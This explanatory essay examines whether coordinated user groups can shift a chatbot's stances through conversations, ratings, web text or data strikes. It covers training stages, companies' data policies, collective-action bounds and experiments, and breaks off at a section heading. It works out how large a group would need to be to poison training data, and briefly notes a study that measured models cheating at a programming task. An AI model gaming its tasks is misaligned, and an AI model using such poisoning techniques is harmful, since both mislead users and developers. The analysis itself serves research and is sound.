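# Can coordinated users steer the values of deployed AI models?

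## How a deployed model gets its values, and where users come in

Large language models produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Companies use them to build chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. People ask these chatbots about contested issues, including abortion, the death penalty and how many immigrants a country should admit. On such issues a model usually has a tendency, either to favor one side or to avoid taking one. The developer's training produces that tendency, but some of the training material comes from users, through their conversations, ratings and writing on the web. This raises the question of whether users who act together can change what a model tends to say, for everyone, in a direction they choose.

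Suppose a few thousand people ask a chatbot "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and get an even-handed survey of the arguments, but they want it to argue for immigration. None of them works for the company or can see its training data. They can talk to the chatbot, press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under its answers, publish text that a later model may train on, or cancel their accounts and say why in public. A group that wanted the chatbot to argue against immigration would have the same options. People who agree to use these options for a shared aim are a coordinated group. What they can achieve depends on which stage of a model's development determines its answer about immigration, and on whether anything they supply reaches that stage.

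### The stages of training

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes data preparation, then pre-training, post-training, and finally evaluation and improvement after deployment. Other developers follow much the same order.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and the model learns to predict it. After this stage the model can write but cannot yet hold a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before any later training. Prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Users contribute to this stage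 as writers, since anything they have published may be in the training text. The developer curates that text by filtering it, removing duplicates and giving some sources more weight than others. What the model learns here underlies all its later training and remains until the company pretrains a successor, though later stages can mask it.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer shows the model sample questions with answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. Lambert describes this stage as teaching format and the basics of following instructions. User conversations are a natural source of questions, but someone else may write the answers. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models.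 Fine-tuning data takes the same form, a question paired with a good answer. If chats from members of the immigration group are picked for review, the members supply the questions and a reviewer following Google's instructions supplies the answers. The effect lasts as long as the model does, and may carry into the next one if the developer reuses the examples.

Preference optimization follows. It makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps:

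1. Human annotators rank several possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. The developer combines the rankings where more than one person judged the same answer.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the results, a second model that predicts how well any answer would score.
4. The developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

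Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the last two steps and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs. With either method, the designers choose the annotators, write their instructions, check their work and decide how to handle disagreements among them. The annotators are usually hired workers, but users can in effect join them by rating answers, if the company feeds those ratings into the same process.

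Coyne's main concern is what standing annotators' judgments have. Annotators may simply extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers have no reason to keep a verdict they disagree with. Annotators may instead supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority over the model as stand-ins for the public, which Coyne thinks requires a random or representative selection of people and probably the developer's consent. A campaign recruits its own members, so it could hardly claim to be representative. A company that took user ratings seriously as evidence of public opinion, or even as a kind of vote, would therefore still have a principled reason to discount a coordinated bloc.

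Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. This training has little to do with opinions about immigration.

In addition to training, developers use two kinds of written instruction. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, normally hidden from the user. The developer can rewrite it at any time, and each change reaches every user of the product at once and lasts until the next rewrite. A behavior specification is a longer document on how the model should behave, which a developer can use to write example answers and to instruct annotators. An annotator asked which answer best fits company policy, one of Coyne's examples of a possible instruction, is applying such a document rather than giving a personal view. User data does not feed into either text, so users can influence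 them only by persuading the people who write them.

Some answers also change without any change to the model. Google notes that some Gemini responses draw on Search results. This is called retrieval, and it means the system looks up documents when it answers. A new web page can change what the chatbot says about immigration soon after a search engine indexes it, and the effect ends when the page drops out of the results.

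### Values, and what would count as steering them

To say that a model's values have changed, one needs a way to measure them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, supply one. They start from questions that call for judgment and not only for facts. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is such a question; "What is the current immigration rate?" is not. Each answer to a question of the first sort takes a stance toward the topic, which is either support, neutral or oppose. A model's value on a topic is then its average distribution over the three stances:

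$$V_s(T) = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(s \mid q_i, a_{ij})$$

Here *T* is the topic, *s* is one of the three stances, *N* is the number of questions on the topic, *q* is a question, *a* is one of the model's five answers to *q*, and *P* is the probability that the answer takes stance *s*. As an invented example, a model that scores 0.20 for support, 0.70 for neutral and 0.10 for oppose over many immigration questions has a mostly neutral value on immigration. If training changes those scores to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the model's value has moved toward support.

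The definition covers only the positions expressed in a model's text, not what the model believes, if it believes anything. "Neutral" includes both refusing to discuss a topic and carefully explaining both sides. If a campaign got a chatbot to stop refusing and start explaining, its members would notice the change, but the score would stay the same.

Other changes are easy to mistake for a change of value. A model that gives a newer figure for annual immigration has changed on a fact. A model that becomes warmer or briefer has changed its tone, which can happen without any change in its stance distribution. Personalization misleads users most easily. Gemini can remember a user's interests and preferences across conversations and follow saved instructions, so someone who has argued with it about immigration for weeks may get different answers than a stranger would. The stranger's answers show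 whether the model itself has changed.

A group has steered a model, in the sense used from here on, when the change passes four tests:

- **Cause.** The group's actions brought it about. Developers revise models constantly for reasons of their own, so a shift that merely follows a campaign proves little.
- **Direction.** The model moved the way the group intended. If thousands of thumbs-down ratings lead the company to make its chatbot refuse all talk of immigration, the group had an effect but did not steer.
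- **Duration.** The change lasts. A web page that colors answers only while it ranks in search results falls short.
- **Reach.** All users meet the changed behavior, including people who have never heard of the group.

### What sets a model's stances: the evidence from *Value Drifts*

Bhatia and colleagues studied when, after pretraining, a model acquires its stances. They took questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots, rewrote them as plain questions, and grouped them by subject. They drew 50 questions from each of 11 contested subjects, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty and religion, for a total of 550. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times, and another model, GPT-4o, classified the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed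 with 92% of them. A second classifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

*Drift magnitude* is the change in a stance's probability from the start to the end of a training stage. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

The study used four models that had been pretrained but not trained further: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. These are small by commercial standards. The researchers fine-tuned each model on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and its English part has about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples, mostly everyday tasks, which an OpenAI model generated from a small set written by people.

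Fine-tuning quickly changed the models' stances. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was assembled to teach a position on immigration, but each leaned in the direction the model moved. Among the examples that touched on the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

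WildChat is the closest thing in the experiment to a company training on its users' chats. The people in those conversations held all sorts of views, but the fine-tuned model learned reticence. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers the model learned to imitate and often refused to take sides. When they examined 500 of the neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A company can therefore train a model on a large volume of user conversations without the model adopting the users' opinions.

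The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models with preference optimization on two standard public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 ranked pairs. They compared DPO, SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO) and PPO (a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model). Stances mostly stayed where fine-tuning had put them. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal to none, which slightly understates their own figures. Across abortion, immigration and climate change, nearly all the shifts on UltraFeedback were under 0.2, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27.

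They attribute this to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Lambert likewise describes preference training as largely a matter of style. If two answers about immigration are both neutral and one is tidier, ranking them gives the model no information about which stance to take on immigration.

To test the explanation they built pairs that did differ in values. For 9,453 prompts they had a larger Qwen model write one answer in support of a position and one against it. They trained once with the supporting answers marked as preferred and once with the marks reversed. The results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, after fine-tuning on WildChat, differ sharply by method:

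| Method | Immigration: change in support when training prefers support | Immigration: change in opposition when training prefers opposition | Abortion: change in support when training prefers support | Abortion: change in opposition when training prefers opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

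With DPO, preference data that contrasts values can overturn the values set by fine-tuning, almost completely in the case of abortion. PPO includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, which held the stances in place; when the researchers loosened it, the stances moved more. SimPO stops training the model toward the preferred answer once that answer leads the rejected one by a fixed margin. The methods' effects also varied by model and topic. For another of the starting models in the same study, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54, more than DPO did. And DPO failed to produce support for racism in the Llama model, where support fell by 0.07 even though the supporting answers were marked as preferred.

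The result suggests that the immigration group's ratings can convey values to the model if the answers people choose between differ in values. But users can only rate what the chatbot has already said. If it produces only neutral answers about immigration, a thumbs-down marks an answer as bad without supplying a better one. Bhatia and colleagues also found that DPO has the most effect when the model already gives the preferred answer a fair probability, so a group pushing in the direction a model already leans has an easier task than one pushing against it.

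Findings from small models and public datasets may not hold for commercial systems, but Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* offers partial evidence that they do. The paper compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two versions were remarkably similar in how they handled ethical dilemmas, how often they refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones, and how often they cheated at a programming task. The team had not expected this and cautions against assuming it of other model families or later Geminis. The tests covered safety, not opinions on immigration, but the results match the pattern in the smaller models. They place much of the influence over a model's values in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, where the developer picks the answers. Neither this paper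 nor *Value Drifts* examined how much pretraining contributes by itself.

### What companies take from their users

A group's conversations and ratings can affect a model's values only if the company trains on them. By late 2026, most of the large AI companies reserved the right to do so. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Meta AI as collecting conversations to improve their responses. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default. The companies' terms differ in the details.

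OpenAI uses conversations from free and paid personal accounts for training by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. If a user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, new conversations aren't used for training.

Anthropic moved toward this position in 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing Claude users until October 8, 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they do not. The company presents this as a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms, calls it a switch from opt-in to opt-out, because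 the revised policy permits training unless the user disables it. Both descriptions are accurate, since users must make a selection to continue, but those who don't want their data used for training now have to refuse.

Google's "Keep activity" setting determines whether the company trains its generative models on a user's chats. While it is on, human reviewers help with the training, and Google keeps the chats they review for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. The training data includes transcripts of spoken and video conversations, but it includes the recordings only if the user opts in.

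Meta offers the least to people who object to having their data used for training. In March 2026, it added a clarification to *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features. PolitiFact concluded in November 2025 that people who post publicly on Meta's platforms and use its chatbot had no way to opt out.

Ratings follow looser rules than conversations do. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may be used for training. Google makes the same exception when "Keep activity" is off, and collects up to the last 24 hours of the user's chats along with the feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, detaches it from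 the user's identity and may train on it. This makes the rating button a coordinated group's most dependable way to submit training data, since it works whatever a member's privacy setting and can send a full conversation along with the rating.

Business customers' data is mostly not used for training. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products, with an exception for feedback. One person with a free account can therefore contribute more to the next model than an office full of people who use a chatbot all day through their employer's account.

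All these terms permit companies to train on user data, but none commits a company to train on a particular chat or rating, use it at a particular stage, or give it a particular weight.

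## How large a coordinated group must be

Even if a company trains on what its users supply, the immigration group still has to know how many people to recruit. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gave this question the mathematical form that most later work uses. The paper was written with gig workers and the platforms that sort and rank them in mind, so its main results concern classifiers, which are programs that read an input, such as a résumé, and give it a label, such as "web developer". For a chatbot, the input becomes a question and the label becomes a stance. The analogy is loose in places, but it shows which quantities matter.

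### A bound on success

In the mathematical model, each person contributes one training example, an input and a label. A share α of the people form a group and alter their examples according to an agreed strategy. The firm trains on all the examples. The group's success, S(α), is the chance that the trained model responds as the group wants. The critical mass for a given level of success is the smallest α that reaches it.

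The basic strategy is to plant a signal. A signal is a change that every member can make to an input, such as a hidden watermark in a video or an unusual formatting character in a résumé. Each member adds the signal and switches the label to the one the group wants, the target label. The group succeeds if the model later gives the target label to inputs that carry the signal. In the version published in 2023, the bound is

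$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

- ξ is the share of ordinary, unaltered examples that already carry the signal. It is close to zero for a character nobody uses and large for a common phrase.
- Δ measures how strongly those ordinary examples favor some other label. It is the gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the target label, taken at the input where the gap is widest. If the target label is already the most likely one everywhere, Δ is 0. If some input with the signal always has the same rival label, Δ is 1.
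- ε measures how far the firm's classifier falls short of the best possible one for its data.

The last term is out of date because Hardt and colleagues corrected the bound's dependence on ε in an August 2024 revision. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that omits that term and replaces Δ with (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε). If the firm has the best possible classifier, ε is 0 and the two versions are the same. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) simplifies the bound further by leaving out Δ, which amounts to assuming the worst case, Δ = 1.

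The bound follows from the fact that the best classifier gives each input the label that appears with it most often in the training data. Suppose a group supplies 1,000 of 100,000 training examples, or 1%, all with the signal and the target label. If ξ is 0.001, then 99 of the other 99,000 examples also carry the signal. In the worst case, all 99 have labels other than the target and fall on inputs where they cancel as many of the group's examples as possible. They can match the group's count only on inputs that make up 99 of its 1,000 examples. The classifier picks the target label for the rest, so the group's success rate is at least 90%.

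If the signal is common, with ξ = 0.1, the group's 1,000 examples are outnumbered by 9,900 ordinary ones that also carry the signal. The formula then gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee 90% success again, the group has to supply half of all the data, so that it has 50,000 examples with the signal, compared with 5,000 ordinary ones.

Solving the bound for α gives the size that is enough for a target level of success S*:

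$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta\,\xi}{1 - S^* + \Delta\,\xi}$$

For 90% success and ε = 0, that works out as follows:

| Ordinary examples that carry the signal (ξ) | Group size if rivals are unanimous (Δ = 1) | Group size if the leading rival is 20 points ahead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |

### Why values are a common signal

A group that wants to change a model's values can't rely on a rare trigger. It could perhaps teach a chatbot to argue for immigration whenever a question contains a certain odd character, but only people who typed that character would see the effect, so the change would reach too few users. The group has to change how the chatbot answers the questions people commonly ask about immigration, in everyday wording, and the training data already contain many answers to those.

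The group also has to displace a stance the model would otherwise take. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, distinguish planting an association from "unplanting" an existing one. A group can plant an association using an input so rare that nobody else's data contradict it, but to unplant one, it has to overcome whatever support the association has in everyone else's data. Moving a chatbot from neutrality on immigration to support for it takes both, since supportive answers have to replace neutral ones as the most likely response.

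The bound also assumes that members can set the label. Chatbot users often can't, because they write the questions while a reviewer or another model writes the answers. Hardt and colleagues have a weaker strategy for such cases, in which members add the signal only to examples that already have the target label. With ε = 0, the guarantee becomes

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-p}{p\,\alpha}\,\xi$$

where *p* is the lowest probability that the target label has for any input in the ordinary data. If *p* is 0.1, a group with the rare signal (ξ = 0.001) needs 9% of the data for 90% success, where 1% was enough before. With the common signal (ξ = 0.1), no group is large enough for the guarantee.

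Each of these group sizes is sufficient, but a smaller group might also succeed, because the bound allows for the least favorable arrangement of everyone else's data. In the common-signal case with Δ = 1, the 50% figure assumes that the ordinary examples fall where they harm the group most. If they are instead spread over the questions in the same proportions as the group's own examples, the group can win every question with a bare majority of the examples that have the signal, which takes only a little over 9% of the data. Whether a real group's threshold is closer to 9% or 50% depends on how other people's answers are distributed, which its members can't see.

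### What experiments found

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained to tag freelancers' résumés with up to ten skills in software and IT. They used 25,000 of 29,783 résumés from a gig-work platform for training and the rest for testing. They trained the model more than 2,000 times, varying the group's size and other conditions. The signal was a small dash, otherwise unused in the résumés, which they inserted every 20 words.

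When the group could change both text and label, it controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data (fewer than 125 résumés). When it could change only the text, it had to add the dash to about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the dataset, depending on how common the skill was. Even then, the model added the target skill to its list of predictions but did not consistently rank it first. As the theory predicts, ranking improved sharply when the researchers weakened the competing evidence by giving some training résumés random labels. The group was less successful when the model was trained for less time, so a firm that trains its model longer is easier to influence.

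The dash is about as rare as a signal can be, so the résumé experiment confirms the theory in a case that favors the group. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) tests something closer to a campaign about values. It simulates a platform with a million records of cars, each rated excellent, good, average or poor, and a group that wants a certain type of SUV to get worse ratings. The combinations of features that defined this type already occurred in the ordinary data, most often with the rating "excellent".

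The version of the bound that allows for finite data required about 10% of the platform's users. In the simulation, just under 5% were enough to make the model predict the rating "poor", and about 3% were enough to stop it from predicting "excellent". The bound was therefore two to three times higher than the share the group needed. The 3% group used a sample of its own members' data to find the strongest alternative rating for each type of car, usually "good", and pushed the model toward that. By the same logic, people who want a chatbot to stop opposing immigration might have more success pushing it toward neutrality than toward support.

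Gauthier and colleagues also found that success comes in steps, since each input has its own threshold. A campaign could change the answer on whether to admit more nurses without changing the answer on asylum. The group's absolute size matters as well as its share of users. The same percentage gave a stronger guarantee when the platform had two million users instead of half a million, because a larger group can pool more data and estimate its chances more accurately. They conclude that larger platforms may be more exposed. For planting, the stronger guarantee partly reflects greater certainty, since members submit the same examples whatever they estimate. For unplanting, better estimates also help members choose what to submit.

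*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with an industry-scale model that suggests how to continue a playlist. Researchers inserted a single song at strategically chosen positions in randomly sampled playlists in the training data, and the model then recommended the song more often. Altering one playlist had little effect. This is closer to steering than the résumé case in one respect. The song needed no trigger at the time of use, unlike the dash in the résumés, so listeners who knew nothing about the campaign could receive the recommendation. The comparison with steering is still limited, because a song can rise in a list of suggestions without displacing a settled answer.

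These calculations assume that the group is a random sample of the population and differs from everyone else only in its strategy, which is unlikely to be true of a political campaign. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a group opposed to SUVs would probably own fewer of them and so have less SUV data to alter. Battiloro and colleagues (2026) show that the guarantees still hold when the group departs from this assumption, but weaken in proportion to the departure.

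### Rivals, free riders and private training

An immigration campaign would probably meet another campaign pushing the other way. Battiloro and colleagues extended the original bound to any number of groups. For group *c*, and again with ε = 0, it reads

$$S_c \ge 1 - \xi_c\,\Delta_c\,\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}}{\alpha_c} - \xi_{\text{overlap}}\,\frac{\bar{\alpha}-\alpha_c-\beta_c}{\alpha_c}$$

Here ᾱ is the combined size of all the groups, and β<sub>c</sub> is the combined size of the other groups that want the same label as group *c*. The overlap term is an upper limit on how much of another group's data can fall on the same inputs. The first subtracted term is the resistance from ordinary users, and the second is the penalty from having rival groups.

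Suppose a group in favor of immigration supplies 5% of the data, a group against it supplies another 5%, and both write about the same questions. The penalty is then 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, which eliminates the guarantee whatever ordinary users do. A rival group with 1% of the data would lower the guarantee by only 20 percentage points, and an allied group would not lower it at all.

Their later paper, which covers finite data, separates three situations for groups of equal size. Groups with the same goal count as one large group. Groups with unrelated goals don't help one another, so dividing a movement into four separate campaigns leaves each with a quarter of the strength. Groups that attach different labels to the same inputs destroy each other's guarantees of success. Battiloro and colleagues illustrated this with four simulated groups that together held 40% of 500,000 records. When the groups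 were of similar size, the average guaranteed success was 0.97 if they all wanted the same label and near zero if they wanted different labels.

They also checked the guarantees against trained models, using synthetic records and US Census data. Gradient-boosted trees, a common kind of classifier, met the guarantee in all 60 configurations. Logistic regression, another common kind, did not meet it in two, both on synthetic data that a linear model fitted poorly.

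Recruitment has an arithmetic of its own. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs each member *c*, and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. A self-interested person then joins only if

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the cost of joining is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, people start to join voluntarily once success passes 20%, and the group then sustains itself. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, success would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible. Freelancers who agree on a secret dash can keep most of the benefit. A steered chatbot behaves the same way for everybody, so outsiders get the full benefit (γ = 1) and nobody has a self-interested reason to join. The immigration group would have to find people who care enough about the cause to join anyway. Political movements ordinarily face this problem, and many do recruit, but it makes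 critical mass harder to reach than the formulas for α suggest.

A developer can also weaken a group without meaning to. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) studied differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any one person's data. At each step of ordinary training, every example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the parameters move by the average push. The usual way to provide differential privacy is to shorten any push that exceeds a set length, then add random noise to the total.

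Both changes hurt a small group. In the strategy that Solanki and colleagues analyze, members choose examples that cancel everyone else's average push and add one toward the model they want. A group with 1% of the data needs an average push about 99 times as strong as the one it cancels. Shortening limits how hard each member can push, and noise blurs the direction. The team proved that the group's guaranteed success falls as the privacy setting gets stricter, and found the same trend when they trained neural networks on several datasets, though groups could still succeed under strict settings. A company that trained on chats this way to protect users' privacy would also make its model harder for coordinated users to steer.

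### Mixed opinions in language models

The theory concerns labels, and the experiments so far used classifiers, recommendations and simulated records. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the corresponding experiment on language models and opinions. No users took part, but the researchers controlled the share of training examples that express a given group's view, which is what a campaign would try to change.

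They started from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. They compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

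The researchers used half of the questions in each set for training, in 25 rewordings each, and the other half to test whether a lean would spread to questions the training had not covered. They then built eleven versions of each corpus, raising the share of examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining examples gave the second group's answer.

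The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, three models that had only been pretrained. Each was put through five separate training sequences, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. One sequence stopped there, one continued with DPO, and one continued with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards each relative to the others. The last two used both DPO and GRPO, in either order. In the main experiment, the earlier stages used a balanced corpus, so that only the mixture in the final stage varied.

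The measure was the share of the model's answers that matched the first group, leaving out answers that matched neither group. If 70% of the corpus gave the Democratic answer and the model gave it 82% of the time, the model had exaggerated the majority by 12 percentage points. The following figures are averages of this exaggeration over the five sequences and all uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. A negative figure means the model leaned less toward the majority than its corpus did.

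| Groups compared | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | covered | +12.1 | +11.5 | +11.6 |
| Party | not covered | −5.4 | −5.3 | +0.8 |
| Education | covered | +14.2 | +5.5 | +11.6 |
| Education | not covered | −16.1 | −17.7 | −11.9 |
| Religion | covered | +12.3 | +11.6 | +14.1 |
| Religion | not covered | −4.8 | −4.5 | −4.2 |

On covered questions, every model exaggerated the majority's share for every pair of groups. A campaign that supplies a minority of the examples on a topic therefore gets less than its share of the model's answers, and one that supplies a majority gets more. The best classifier in Hardt and colleagues' theory is the extreme case, because it always gives the most common label. The language models fell between that extreme and reproducing the proportions in their data.

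The models also moved toward the majority on questions the training had not covered, but less. Most of this movement came as one side's share of the examples rose from 30% to 70%, and beyond that, more one-sided examples changed little. A group that wrote only about border walls could expect some effect on answers about refugees, but writing more about walls would not increase it much.

The exaggeration also depended on the training method. It was smallest for sequences that ended in GRPO and larger for fine-tuning alone and sequences that ended in DPO. Reasoning had a larger effect. When models were trained on examples that included reasoning and then wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers roughly followed the proportions in the corpus. The lean remained and still grew with the group's share, but most of the exaggeration disappeared. Current chatbots often reason before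 they answer, so their behavior may be closer to proportional than the table suggests.

Liu and colleagues next tested how easily further training removes a political lean. They prepared eleven copies of the Llama model that ranged from giving no Democratic answers to giving almost nothing else. A second round of fine-tuning on a corpus with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers produced a balanced model from every starting point. With DPO instead, a balanced corpus hardly moved the models, and those with an extreme lean needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not balance certain models with any mixture.

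DPO can apparently overturn a model's stance when the training data are one-sided, but it does much less when they are mixed. That would explain why the DPO result differs from the one in *Value Drifts*, where every training pair favored the same side and DPO nearly reversed a model's position on abortion. A campaign's ratings would reach the developer along with everyone else's, so the mixed case is more realistic.

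A shift that comes late in training may also be fragile. The researchers scaled back the changes from the final stage and tested the models again. Models that the later stages had moved from Republican to Democratic answers switched back on 57% to 59% of the questions where they had given Democratic answers. Models that had leaned Republican throughout didn't switch on any. So two models can give the same answers but differ in how easily the developer could reverse them.

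A model's lean can outlast it by passing to other models trained on its answers. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues did this with 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, none of which asked for an opinion. The smaller models still took on some of the larger model's political, educational or religious lean in every combination the researchers tried. If a company trains other models on a steered model's output, a campaign's effect could spread to systems the campaign's members never used.

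These experiments have limits. The models chose from numbered options instead of writing free answers, and they are much smaller than commercial chatbots. The experiments represented each group's opinion by its most common answer, even on questions where the two groups' views barely differed. No developer was filtering the data or training the model toward neutrality. The results show how a model responds to a mixture of opinions already in its training data.

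### A share of which data?

Liu and colleagues varied a group's share of examples that were all about the disputed questions, whereas α in Hardt and colleagues' model is a group's share of all the data. These shares can be very different. If a fine-tuning set has one million examples, 2,000 of them about immigration, a group that adds 2,000 more on immigration supplies about 0.2% of the total but half of the examples on that topic.

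The bound gives the same picture when one counts examples. With ε = 0, it is equivalent to

$$S \ge 1 - \Delta \times \frac{\text{other people's examples that carry the signal}}{\text{the group's examples}}$$

A group that wants a 90% guarantee against unanimous opposition has to outnumber the other examples on its topic ten to one, in both the rare-signal and common-signal cases. The immigration group would need 20,000 examples, which is about 2% of the full set but 91% of the material on immigration. If the most common rival stance led by only 20 points on each question, 4,000 examples would be enough, or 0.4% of the full set. For a campaign, whether a signal is "common" depends on how many examples the group has to outnumber. That is hard to judge from a percentage of the full set without knowing how much of the set concerns the topic.

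Liu and colleagues found some direct evidence that adding unrelated data doesn't stop models from exaggerating the majority opinion. They mixed general-knowledge and science questions into the opinion corpora, using as many as 12,500 from one collection, while the opinion corpora had at most 2,500 examples. The models still exaggerated the majority in all five sequences, even though opinions made up a smaller share of the training data. In *Value Drifts*, models also took their stances from the lean of the relevant examples in datasets that were mostly about other things. None of these datasets approaches the size of a commercial one, so nobody has shown how much unrelated data it would take before a lean no longer affects the model.

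The relevant count also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the other examples on immigration include decades of news, speeches and arguments from the web, and no plausible group could write more than that. Share may not be the right measure for every effect, though, because experiments with planted documents suggest that a fixed number can sometimes be enough, however large the corpus is. In fine-tuning, a few thousand examples could be a majority on the topic if members could supply the answers. In preference training, a bloc of voters might cast most of the ratings on the few comparisons between different stances, even if it cast only a tiny fraction of all ratings. Users can't look up any of these totals, so a group that knew how many examples it had submitted still couldn't tell whether they made up 1% or 60% of the training examples on immigration.

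## Withholding data

A group can withhold its data even if it doesn't know how much of the training data it supplies. Members of the immigration group could hold a data strike, in which they together turn off training on their chats, stop rating answers, delete old posts and block AI companies from their websites. This takes less effort than planting examples because nobody has to write anything. But a strike also removes the strikers' own views from the data, which is a problem for a group that wants those views in the model.

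### Data as leverage

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets out a wider framework that includes data strikes. Technology companies depend on data that the public produces by clicking, rating and posting, so people who control enough of that data can put pressure on a company. The framework lists three ways to do so, called data levers.

In a data strike, people withhold new data or delete old data to make a company's system work worse and so pressure the company into concessions. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data. Someone who hates pop music might leave it playing in an empty room so that the music service recommends pop to other people who hate it. In conscious data contribution, people give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer, so that the company they object to loses its advantage.

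Vincent and colleagues consider demands about privacy, pay, content moderation and similar matters, which a company's managers decide. Users damage the system, or threaten to, in order to get the managers to act. Only one variant of poisoning, posting false reviews to promote a product, aims directly at a particular output. Poisoning can also turn into a strike, since a company that detects the bad data may delete it.

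Deleting old data does little if the company keeps the models trained on that data. Vincent and colleagues point to one precedent for deleting the models too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

### Simulated strikes on a movie recommender

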